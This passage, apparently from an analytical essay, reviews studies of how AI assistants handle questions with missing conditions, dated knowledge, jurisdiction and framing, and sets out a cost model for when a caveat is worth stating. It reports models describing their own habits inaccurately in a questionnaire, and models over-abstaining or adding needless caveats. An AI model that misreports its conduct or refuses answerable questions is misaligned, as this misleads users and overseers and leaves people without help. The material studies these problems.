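One of the study's findings seems to count against scope signals. Wen and colleagues tested four conditions, with scope, terms, preferences or all three removed. In three of the four, the reports lost more quality in runs with a stated assumption than in unaware runs.

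They suggest that an agent may overlook a mild gap when the intended meaning is easy to guess, and notice a gap when the meaning is in doubt. If so, the agent states an assumption because the case is hard, and stating it doesn't cause the loss.

Suppose 80 of 100 questions have a mild gap that lowers the report's quality by 10 points, and 20 have a severe gap that lowers it by 50. The agent states an assumption in 15 of the severe cases and 5 of the mild ones, and doing so has no effect on the report. Reports with a stated assumption lose an average of (15 × 50 + 5 × 10) / 20 = 40 points, while those without one lose (5 × 50 + 75 × 10) / 80 = 12.5 points. The 27.5-point difference makes stating an assumption look harmful, but it arises only because the agent states assumptions more often when the gap is severe.

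The two groups of runs also differed in their mix of benchmarks. By the published percentages, about half of the runs that stated an assumption after losing their scope came from DeepResearch Bench, which supplied only about 15% of those questions. Scores fell less on that benchmark than on ResearchQA, so the mix probably doesn't explain the larger losses, but it does show that the comparison isn't between similar questions.

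Stating an assumption could still do harm. An agent that commits early to one reading of the question may search only for material that fits it, while one that never considers the missing condition may write a vaguer report that happens to cover what the user wanted. The published results can't rule this out.

An experiment could test whether stating assumptions improves an agent's answers. Researchers would give the agent the same incomplete question many times and decide at random whether to tell it to state its assumptions. Both sets of runs would contain the same questions, so any difference in quality would come from the instruction. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of whether asking questions helps. They tested agents that use a web browser on behalf of simulated users, and reran GPT-6 Astra on the same requests with a rule requiring at least one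 question before acting. The share of requirements it met hardly changed (0.434 without the rule and 0.421 with it). Comparing the tasks on which the agent chose to ask with those on which it didn't could have given a very different impression.

Even a randomized test with the same scoring would miss the main benefit of stating an assumption. The judge checks a report against the complete question, so a report about coughing up blood gets little extra credit for opening with "I assume you mean bleeding from the lungs". But a surgeon who meant bleeding from the tonsils could stop reading there. Researchers could measure this benefit by adding the sentence to finished reports, or deleting it, and seeing how quickly readers notice that a report doesn't cover their case.

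### Failing to notice a gap and failing to mention it

A model may fail to mention a missing condition because it hasn't detected the gap, or because it has detected the gap and answers anyway. The first problem requires better judgement about questions, and the second requires a change in how the model responds.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, argue that the problem is largely habit. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had marked questions as ambiguous or not. In one test the models simply answered the questions, and in the other they judged whether each one was ambiguous. The table shows the results for six of the models when they had no supporting documents.

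| Model | Judged ambiguous questions to be ambiguous | Judged clear questions to be ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

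GPT-4.1 labeled three-quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on almost none of them, which fits the paper's title. However, it also labeled over half of the clear questions as ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B applied that label almost equally often to clear and ambiguous questions, so its labels hardly helped to tell them apart.

Some of these false alarms could be ambiguities that the dataset's annotators missed. That can't explain most of them, since GPT-4.1 also flagged as ambiguous 52.2% of the dataset's rewritten questions, which have a single meaning. More probably, asking a model whether a question is ambiguous prompts it to find an ambiguity. A model that acted on all those flags would question its users constantly. So "knowing" is too strong a word for what most of these models did, and they stayed silent partly because they were poor at detecting ambiguity.

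A model can correctly call a question ambiguous but misidentify the reason. When the models rightly called a question ambiguous, they attributed this to different people or things sharing a name more often than human annotators did, and to missing scope less often. An example of missing scope is "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with continents or single battles.

Su and Cardie's test also had no separate category for stated assumptions. If someone asks who played Annie, "Aileen Quinn played her in the 1982 film" specifies the version, but the test would count it as a plain answer. The tested models are old, and some later ones may behave differently.

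*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) makes a similar claim about a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. Two people judged that at least 96% of a sample of vague requests called for a question, but without special prompting the model asked one only 2% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to suppressed behaviour in the model. However, the two people could see what was missing because each vague request appeared next to its complete version, which the model did not have.

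Reasoning models offer better evidence because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can check those steps for signs that a model detected the missing condition. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, using problems that lacked a necessary fact, many of them mathematical or medical. They reported the following breakdown.

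| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Noticed it but answered anyway | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Noticed it and declined to answer | 18.6% | 21.1% |

Both failures are common, but failing to notice the missing condition is more common. The middle row may include some answers that stated an assumption, because Gu and colleagues recorded only whether a model committed to an answer.

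They then trained the models to state whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it. Afterwards, the models declined in over 99% of cases where they detected a gap. The Qwen model still missed the gap in 27% of the problems, and these misses made up nearly all its remaining failures. The training also reduced correct answers on complete problems, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen model.

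A model may also detect a problem without mentioning it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied the internal activity of 11 models as they read questions with no possible answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Models often didn't acknowledge the problem, and sometimes answered "0" to this example. Yet a single pattern in a model's internal activity, measured before it began its reply, separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939. When the researchers strengthened or weakened this pattern in some models, those models became more or less likely to acknowledge the problem.

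An impossible question differs from an incomplete one, though. The rules of mathematics settle whether a cotangent exists, but whether "this chief" needs a name depends on the conversation. Readings of internal activity can also pick up superficial features. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that, for one widely used set of questions, it was possible to predict which were answerable from the words alone, without a language model, with an AUROC of 0.87. Du and Hu reduced this risk by pairing impossible questions with similar answerable ones.

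*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that sets up engineering design calculations from written briefs and tags the values it has assumed. When the researchers limited its questions to the tagged values, it stopped asking needless questions about complete briefs, but three results that had been right became wrong because it didn't ask about values it had tagged as assumed. The researchers suggest that the software could track unanswered assumptions itself, so that raising them wouldn't depend on the agent.

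### Newer models on everyday tasks

Most of the models in these studies are old, small or open-weight, and many of the questions were trivia or exam problems. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 86 everyday tasks such as planning a trip. The models could search the web and ask a simulated user questions.

The GPT and Claude models, except for the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions when information was missing. Qwen's and Google's models more often treated a guess as a fact. A traveller who relies on public transport might then book a room before discovering that the plan requires a car. A judge model classified the responses and agreed with the majority of human annotators about 84% of the time. That is accurate enough to show a broad difference between model families, but not to rank similar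 models.

So the 5.7% from *Wrong with Confidence* may not be typical of current assistants. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and instructions, and any of these differences could explain the gap. For example, a trip plan leaves far more room for a model to mention an assumption than a one-line answer.

Newer agents also disappoint users more often by mishandling what users say than by missing conditions they leave out. In Li and colleagues' browser tests, nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 69% of the requirements on average when they received the original instructions and 44% when simulated users asked in their own words. Of the cases that lost points, only 17% did so entirely because of requirements the user hadn't mentioned. In 60%, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. When agents asked questions, only 24% of the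 questions were about something the user had left out.

Asking a model how it handles missing information doesn't show developers what it does in practice. Song and colleagues gave 14 of their models a questionnaire about their usual behaviour. In 62% of the responses, the models described typically proceeding with clearly marked assumptions, but they did so in only about 36% of the tasks where it was relevant. In 91%, they described asking the user questions both before and after giving a first answer, but they did this in 16% of tasks.

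## Limits of date, place and framing

People leave some conditions out of almost every question because they take them for granted. Someone who asks for the minimum wage usually means the one in force today, where they live. But a model learned its answer from text collected months or years earlier, much of it about other places.

### How a model's knowledge gets a date

A model's training cutoff is the date when its developer stops collecting training text, and the model learns nothing in training about later events. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs for several models, such as January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and warns that the models may not know what happened afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, which is written for developers, lists both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". Both are January 2026 for this model, but they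 can differ because training data tends to include less text about the last months before a cutoff.

Training data has thin coverage of events shortly before its cutoff because people keep writing about an event for years. If the data ends in June 2026, it may include five years of commentary on a law from 2021 but only a few weeks on one from May 2026. *KoAGE* (2026) shows the effect with new Korean words. On words collected from the web, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69% for words first recorded in 2020, 57% for 2024, 42% for 2025 and 26% for 2026. Some of the newest words may have appeared after the cutoff, but on a separate set taken from expert reports, accuracy had already fallen from 71% for 2020 to 41% for 2024.

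A model's knowledge can become thin long before its stated cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 was therefore accurate as an outer limit, but the model's knowledge of the news was patchy for nearly two years before it. Some of the drop from 1.25 to 0.93 may be caution, since the model also declined to answer more often (47% of questions, up from 29%).

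Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much because the answer can be wrong, as two older models show. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than both its developer's date and the measured one. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, but its measured cutoff, where its scores dropped, was September 2023, and OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024.

The date can also vary by subject. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model's knowledge matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which version each model predicted best. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best matched versions from 2019.

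The cause was old text in new collections. A 2023 web crawl picks up many copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years earlier, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data came from before 2023. Models trained on another collection, the Pile, did match its Wikipedia copy closely, partly because the developers deliberately included that copy three times.

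Cheng and colleagues imagine a layperson who takes tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose version of the tax code is from 2022. A notice stating the 2023 cutoff would make this person more confident in outdated tax rules.

### Models that know about a change but answer from before it

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts, which changed the correct form of every postal address. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on this reform. One question is which province contains the commune of Hòa Hiệp. The answer used to be Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu and is now Ho Chi Minh City.

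At least 20 of the models could name the new province for at least half of the affected places when the question mentioned the reorganization. Without that reminder, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. GPT-5.5 gave only the old province every time, even though it had access to the current date. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month often fixed this, and six models then got every answer right.

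Where the date appears affects the answer. Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models given the date there still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. When the models could reason and the question itself began with "as of", seven of eight never gave the old province alone. But the date also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to mistakenly put places unaffected by the reform in neighbouring provinces.

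van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a similar split in open models. They asked models for the current year, and separately had them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there", where "was" implies that 2024 is over and "will" that it isn't. A year given in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of tests but the year implied by the verb in only 1.7%. This doesn't prove that verb tenses have anything to do with Vietnamese addresses. It does show that a model can state the right date without applying it to the rest of its output.

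A question about an abolished district is arguably about the old map, so the old province could be a fair answer. Phan and Nguyen tested this by using the places' new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then mostly put the new province first, which supports this reading for those two models. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

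Fable 5.1 usually handled the old addresses more usefully. In 70% of its answers, it gave the old province and then mentioned the change, with wording like "Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, now part of Ho Chi Minh City". This signals the answer's scope and helps both a reader with an old document and one posting a letter. Fable 5.1 scored 2% on the study's main measure, which accepts only the new name on its own.

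### What web search fixes

Web search lets an assistant answer from text written after its cutoff. In the Vietnamese test, small models that knew nothing of the reform answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly when Phan and Nguyen gave them an up-to-date passage. When the models also received an old passage, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated, and adding a date to each passage lowered that share by at most 4 percentage points. Given both passages, five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers 0% to 5% of the time. These models also differed from the small ones in size or developer, so their knowledge may not be the only reason they did better.

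A search can also return a page that is true but about another year or jurisdiction. SituatedQA (Zhang and Choi, 2021) and similar datasets test whether a system can find the answer for the right date or country, using questions whose answers change with time or place, such as who is prime minister of India. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether true text about the wrong date or country can lead a model to change an answer it would otherwise get right.

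They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short texts. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. The texts are:

- correct: the wage on 1 January 1997 was $4.25;
- true but inapplicable: the wage on 1 January 1998 was $5.15;
- false: the wage on 1 January 1997 was $5.15.

The inapplicable text and the false text therefore support the same wrong answer. In other questions, the inapplicable text describes a different place or thing. One question is about Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio (population 2,091), but the inapplicable text describes Adams Township in Coshocton County (population 790).

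Wang and colleagues gave the questions to six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and looked at those each model answered correctly without any text. For these questions, the inapplicable text alone led the models to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and the false text alone did so 75.4% of the time. When the correct text was also present, the inapplicable text misled them only 0.9% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the false text. This makes sense, because a wage for 1997 and a wage for 1998 don't contradict each other. So, at least in this test, inapplicable pages are mainly a danger when a search fails to find the right one.

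To test whether the models noticed that the text was about something else, Wang and colleagues took 200 of the questions and asked each model separately whether the inapplicable text matched the entity, time and place in the question. Every text stated all three explicitly, but the models wrongly called it applicable in 401 of 1,200 cases and said they couldn't determine it in another 50. The last column of the table counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without any text.

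| Model | Called the text applicable (of 200) | Chose the wrong answer despite calling the text inapplicable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 6 | 13 of 99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21 | 10 of 91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 4 of 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 6 of 32 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 89 | 38 of 61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 109 | 5 of 50 |

Size doesn't explain the spread, since the largest model did worst and a model less than half its size did second best. (The largest one ran in a compressed form, which may have hurt it.)

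Recognizing the mismatch helped but did not prevent wrong answers. On average, the models chose the wrong answer 66.1% of the time when they had called the text applicable and 20.3% of the time when they had called it inapplicable. Without OLMo, the second figure falls to 12.0%. Gemma recognized nearly every mismatch, but 13 of its 14 wrong answers came on questions where it had done so. The judgement and the answer came from separate requests, though, so Gemma may not have checked for a mismatch while it was answering. A developer could try having the model check each page's date and place before it answers.

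Instructing the models to use only applicable text cut wrong answers from the inapplicable text to 15.1%, but it cut right answers from 56.8% to 7.0%. The models chose "Insufficient information" 77.9% of the time, partly because the instruction also ruled out using outside knowledge to correct the text. More worryingly, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models had only the correct text.

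The multiple-choice format excluded what would often be the best reply: "It was $5.15 in January 1998. I don't have a figure for 1997." This reply is neither an abstention nor a wrong answer, and the user can see which year is missing.

Wang and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' reasoning and tested no large commercial model, so current assistants may well do better. But a real web page is longer than one sentence and may not state its year or jurisdiction near the relevant figure. Even a page that states its jurisdiction can mislead a reader elsewhere. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required action. The model applied US workplace standards and didn't mention that 15 µg/dL had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. This is at least as much a problem of place as of outdated knowledge, which is how Pęzik and colleagues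 treat it, because a European rule doesn't change what US law requires. An answer that began "Under US rules" would have warned a factory manager in Poland that it might not apply there.

### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Voting rules depend on date and place. Deadlines change from one election to the next, and US states differ on who must register, by when, and with which documents. A page about these rules can go out of date within weeks because a lawsuit or bill can change them. ISD, a research organisation, considered such lawsuits and bills, along with recent rule changes, when it chose ten states for a test of chatbots.

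*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a larger test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The questions were Google autocomplete suggestions in their original wording, so they resembled what voters type.

In a sample from October 2026, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% were rated as capable of misleading a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven systems gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

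Web access evidently didn't solve the problem. Over the whole project, the systems gave about ten citations per answer, so most of them were drawing on web pages. The 13.9% figure combines outdated facts with other inaccuracies, so it doesn't show how often errors came from pages about another year or state. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the same election, found that accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

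The systems also refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Naming the state and the election in each answer, as in "For Arizona's general election on 3 November 2026", would help voters notice when an answer is for a different state or election. But the label has to come from the source. If an assistant takes a deadline from a 2024 page and writes "2026" in front of it, the label makes the mistake harder to spot.

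### Answers that depend on a framing

An assistant can usually look up or ask for a date or a place. But some answers depend on a choice of definition, value or theory, and no search will show which choice is correct.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) gives the example "Which continent is the most diverse?" There are only a few possible answers, but the right one depends on what "diverse" means. Africa has the greatest human genetic variation, Asia has slightly more living languages than Africa, and South America has the most plant species.

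The answer "Africa" doesn't show which frame the assistant chose. "Africa has the greatest human genetic diversity" does, and that is enough for a student with a biology worksheet, who can see that this is the sense they need. Someone writing a pub quiz needs several answers, because there is no single answer that all the players would accept. In general, naming the frame is enough if the reader could recognize the wrong one and ask for another. If the reader doesn't know that other frames exist, or is mainly trying to choose between them, the assistant should give the main alternatives and explain what each one implies.

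An unemployment rate depends on who counts as unemployed. Suppose that in a town of 100 adults, 90 have jobs, 5 are looking for one, and 5 want one but have given up looking. The usual rate leaves out people who have stopped looking, so it is 5/95, or 5.3%. Counting them gives 10/100, or 10%. "5.3% by the standard definition" is enough for a journalist comparing the town with the national headline rate, which uses the same definition. A councillor who asks whether residents are struggling to find work needs both figures, because the gap between them is part of the answer.

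Framing an answer is harder when "best" depends on a value judgment. Suppose a health official has 100 doses of a vaccine and asks for the best place to use them. In a nursing home they would prevent 10 deaths among people with about 8 years left to live, and in a factory 4 deaths among people with about 40 years left. The nursing home saves more lives, but the factory saves more years of life (160 against 80). An assistant that replies "To save the most lives, use them in the nursing home" states its frame, but it also makes the official's hardest decision without showing what the other option offers. If the official had already said that the goal was to minimize deaths, the same reply would be complete.

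Sometimes an answer depends on a theory that the evidence doesn't settle. In textbook quantum mechanics, for example, a radioactive atom decays by pure chance. In pilot-wave theory, the moment of decay follows from the exact starting positions of the particles, which nobody can measure. In the many-worlds theory, the atom both decays and doesn't, in different branches of reality. All three give the same half-lives, so an assistant can tell a technician how much of a sample will be left on Friday without mentioning any of them. But if a student asks whether physics has proved that the world is random, the assistant should explain all three. "In standard quantum mechanics, yes" isn't enough, because the student may take "standard" to mean "proved".

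A confidence figure such as "60% sure it's Africa" is of little use here because the user already knows what they meant, just as the gardeners knew their regions.

Listing every frame would be tiresome, and Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often the useful one. They want assistants to offer alternatives when a user asks for them, when they would help someone learn or explore, and when many people put the same question to the same system. In their tests, leading models asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers always gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know of about 200 proofs. The tests didn't cover frames, but models could repeat the same frame in a similar way. If thirty pupils ask the same assistant which continent is the most diverse, their teacher may receive thirty essays about African genetics. Even if every essay states its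 definition of diversity, the pupils may not learn that the question has another answer.

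## When a limit is worth stating

Most answers have more limits than anyone would want to read. Suppose a visitor asks an assistant how to get from the railway station to the hospital, and the assistant replies, "Take the number 12 bus." That answer is wrong on Sundays, when the 12 doesn't run. It is also wrong during a strike, on the day of the city marathon, and for a passenger whose wheelchair doesn't fit on the older buses. Listing every exception would be tiresome, but if the assistant mentioned none of them, some visitors would wait for a bus they can't take.

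### The argument in four premises

The case for stating a limit has four premises:

1. People apply an answer to their own case.
2. The assistant can tell that the answer fails in some of those cases.
3. If the assistant says so, some people will act differently.
4. Saying so costs less than the harm it prevents.

The first premise is less obvious than it looks. People ask for directions in order to follow them, but people who share a context also share many of its limits. A visitor who has just mentioned a Tuesday appointment doesn't need a warning about Sundays, and neither does a resident who knows the timetable. If speakers left out only what their listeners could fill in, plain answers would rarely mislead.

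People often ask a question because they don't know enough to fill in the limit themselves. A resident, for example, doesn't need to ask which bus to take. In the experiments on generics, laypeople also read research findings more broadly than specialists did. An assistant can reasonably leave out a limit when the conversation provides the context for it, but it shouldn't assume that every asker already knows the limit.

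One objection to the second premise is that nobody can list all of an answer's limits. The computer scientist John McCarthy described a version of this as the qualification problem, in which no list covers every condition that has to hold for an action to succeed. A trip could be delayed by a strike or a marathon, but also by roadworks, floods or a driver who oversleeps. A partial list could even do harm if a reader thought it was complete.

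However, the premise requires the assistant to know only some of the limits. Bus companies print "not Sundays" on their timetables but not "unless the driver is ill", and passengers can still use them. An assistant can also avoid implying that its list is complete, as in "The 12 doesn't run on Sundays, and I haven't checked for roadworks." In practice, though, an assistant can't state a limit it hasn't noticed, and models often fail to notice missing conditions.

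As for the third premise, people may ignore disclaimers, and the experiments on disclaimers had mixed results. But "Not on Sundays" is more specific than a general disclaimer, and the visitor can compare it with their plans. It is unclear how many people would act on it, but stating the limit may be worthwhile even if few do.

One objection to the fourth premise is that caveats dilute an answer. Each one takes time to read and pushes the useful part further down, and people who see too many learn to skip them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Apparently users disliked overly assertive phrasing as well as needless caveats.

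Blanket caveats could also affect what a model learns. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, considers a rule to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up. It warns that a model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the user might come to care more about covering itself than about the person. If so, training a model to add needless caveats to one kind of answer could make its other answers worse too.

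These are good reasons to object to a long list of caveats, but they don't show that a visitor would be better off without "except on Sundays". Whether that warning is worth including depends on how likely the visitor is to need it and how much trouble it would save them.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the asker is outside the answer's domain of validity, which here means travelling on a Sunday. Let L be the loss they suffer if they rely on the answer anyway, r the chance that they heed a stated limit, and c the cost of including it, which every asker pays. If the assistant says nothing about the limit, the expected cost is pL. If it states the limit, the expected cost is

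p(1 − r)L + c,

because only the people who ignore the warning still suffer the loss. Stating the limit is therefore better when

p·r·L > c.

Suppose we measure time in units of six seconds. Reading the warning and thinking about it takes one unit, so c = 1. A visitor who waits for a bus that isn't coming loses ten minutes, so L = 100. Suppose also that 40% of Sunday travellers would heed the warning, so r = 0.4. The assistant could also ask, "Which day are you travelling?" Reading and answering that takes 30 seconds, or 5 units, and we assume for now that asking always settles whether the warning applies.

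If the visitor could be travelling on any day, p is one in seven, or roughly 15%. The expected loss is then 15 for saying nothing, 0.15 × 0.6 × 100 + 1 = 10 for stating the limit, and 5 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If the visitor has mentioned a weekday appointment, p might be 1%, to allow for a change of plan. The expected losses are then 1, 1.6 and 5, so the assistant should just answer.

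With these numbers, silence has the lowest expected loss when p is below 2.5%, stating the limit does between 2.5% and 6.7%, and asking does above that. The middle range is narrow because the example assumes that asking always settles the matter. Real users may not have chosen a day yet, or may close the app without replying. If asking settled the matter only 60% of the time and the assistant otherwise answered without stating the limit, the expected loss from asking at p = 15% would be 5 + 0.15 × 0.4 × 100 = 11, slightly more than from stating the limit.

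The argument also requires only a weak version of the third premise. At p = 15%, stating the limit is better than silence as long as more than one in 15 Sunday travellers heeds it, so it would be worth stating even if 90% of them ignored it.

The assistant may misestimate p. If it mistakes a 15% chance for 1%, it gives a plain answer, and the expected loss is 10 units higher than if it had asked. If it mistakes a 1% chance for 15%, it asks a needless question, and the expected loss is only 4 units higher than for a plain answer. An assistant that thinks the two values equally likely can use their average, 8%. The expected loss is then 8 units for a plain answer, 5.8 for stating the limit and 5 for asking, so it should still ask.

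A warning can also put off people whom the answer does cover. A visitor travelling on a holiday Monday might wonder whether the Sunday timetable applies and take a taxi, although the 12 is running. If f is the chance that someone inside the domain wrongly gives up on the answer, and G is what they lose by doing so, the rule becomes

p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G.

Suppose f is 5% and G is 20. When p is 15%, the warning saves 6 units and loses 1.85, so it is still worthwhile. When p is 3%, it saves 1.2 and loses 1.97, so it fails this test, though it would have passed the simpler one.

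### When several caveats compete

When the stakes are high, the rule lets in many limits. If the question were about a medicine and a mistake did 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, the assistant would have to state any limit that applied to more than one asker in 4,000. Dozens of limits might qualify, and the answer would look like the leaflet in a box of tablets, which few people read to the end.

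The rule fails here because it tests each caveat alone, while readers see them together. Suppose the 12 also stops short of the hospital late in the evening, 3% of visitors travel then, none of them on a Sunday, and L is still 100 for both problems. A warning about evenings passes the simple test by itself, since 0.03 × 0.4 × 100 = 1.2. But suppose readers are less attentive when there are two warnings, so that r falls from 0.4 to 0.3 for each.

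The Sunday warning alone saves 0.15 × 0.4 × 100 − 1 = 5 units. Both warnings together save (0.15 + 0.03) × 0.3 × 100 − 2 = 3.4 units. So adding the second warning makes the answer worse, even though it would be worth stating by itself. It prevents 0.9 units of loss, but reading it adds 1 unit and the attention it draws away from the Sunday warning adds another 1.5.

The fall from 0.4 to 0.3 is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If r stayed at 0.4, the two warnings would save 5.2 units, slightly more than one warning alone. But the example shows how to account for dilution without giving up on caveats. An assistant should start with the warning that prevents the most expected loss. When it considers adding another, it should subtract any benefit lost by weakening the earlier ones. This usually favours one or two specific limits over a paragraph of general ones.

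### Five ways to respond

Stating a limit and asking a question are two of at least five possible responses. The table compares them for the visitor, using the original figures and two further assumptions. An answer that names the Sunday bus takes 2 units to read, but 60% of Sunday travellers heed it because it gives them an alternative. If the assistant declines to answer, everyone has to check the timetable, which takes two minutes, or 20 units.

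| Response | Example | Cost at p = 15% | Cost at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | "Take the 12." | 15 | 1 |
| Narrow the claim | "From Monday to Saturday, take the 12." | 10 | 1.6 |
| Answer by branches | "Take the 12, or the 14 on Sundays." | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ask | "Which day are you travelling?" | 5 | 5 |
| Abstain | "Please check the timetable." | 20 | 20 |

Narrowing the claim is useful when the assistant knows that its answer has a limit but doesn't know what is true beyond it. For example, an assistant without a Sunday timetable can honestly answer only for "Monday to Saturday".

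Branches are better when there are only a few and the assistant knows them all. The visitor gets a complete answer without another exchange and can still use it if their plans change. But a question with four independent yes-or-no conditions can have 16 branches, and most readers would rather answer a question or two than search through them.

Asking the user for a missing fact works well when they know it and it changes the answer a lot, but badly when they would have to go and find out. Someone with a question about an old wall may not know whether the paint contains lead, so asking them leaves them with the difficult part. The assistant would do better to explain how to test the paint, or to describe a way of working that is safe in either case.

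Abstaining does worst in the table because 85% of visitors lose an answer that was right for them. Abstaining makes more sense when a mistake would do serious harm and neither the assistant nor the user can tell which case applies. The user might then need a laboratory or a professional more than another sentence from the assistant.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid the choice by changing the answer. If the 14 ran every day and took only 20 seconds longer than the 12, recommending it to everyone would result in a loss of about 3.3 units. That is less than the loss from any of the five responses when p is 15%, and nobody has to read a caveat.

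### Finding the limits that change the answer

The cost rule can't be applied until the assistant has a limit to test. One way to find candidates is to look for words in the question that have several readings and check whether those readings lead to different answers. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, describe a method called ShaQ that does this. It uses language models in four roles:

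1. A "localizer" picks out the ambiguous phrases in the question.
2. A "generator" writes several possible readings of each phrase.
3. An "answerer" answers the question repeatedly under every combination of readings.
4. A "clusterer" groups answers that mean the same thing.

ShaQ then calculates how much the answers vary and how much of the variation would disappear if the user clarified each phrase. It measures variation as entropy, which is 0 bits if all the answers agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two.

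Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", in which they treat two phrases as ambiguous. With two readings of each, the answerer has four combinations to work through. Suppose the user could mean city A or city B, and the height could include an antenna or not. The tallest building in A is 200 metres to the roof and 230 with its antenna. The one in B is 150 metres and has no antenna.

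The four combinations of city and antenna give the answers 200, 230, 150 and 150. If the combinations are equally likely, the answer has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Learning the city leaves 1 bit if it is A and none if it is B, an average of 0.5, so it removes 1 bit. Learning the antenna always leaves two equally likely answers, or 1 bit, so it removes only 0.5. An assistant that can ask only one question should therefore ask about the city.

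More formally, the value of clarifying a set of phrases S is

v(S) = H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, C_S)],

where x is the question, Y the answer, C_S the readings of the phrases in S, H entropy, and E the average over those readings. The amount that one phrase adds can depend on which others the user has already clarified. ShaQ averages it over every order in which the user could clarify them. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. It guarantees that the phrases' shares add up to the whole, as 1 and 0.5 add up to 1.5 here.

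ShaQ is useful for deciding what to mention because it gives a phrase with many readings a score of zero if they all lead to the same answer.

Lee and colleagues tested whether ShaQ's total score could separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. On AmbigQA, the dataset that Su and Cardie used, it reached an AUROC of 0.66 with GPT-4, compared with 0.61 for the best existing method. When GPT-5.4 mini generated and grouped the answers instead, an older method that scores the question as a whole did slightly better than ShaQ (0.65 against 0.64). On AmbiEnt, where a model judges whether one ambiguous sentence follows from another, ShaQ had a much larger lead (0.78 against 0.59).

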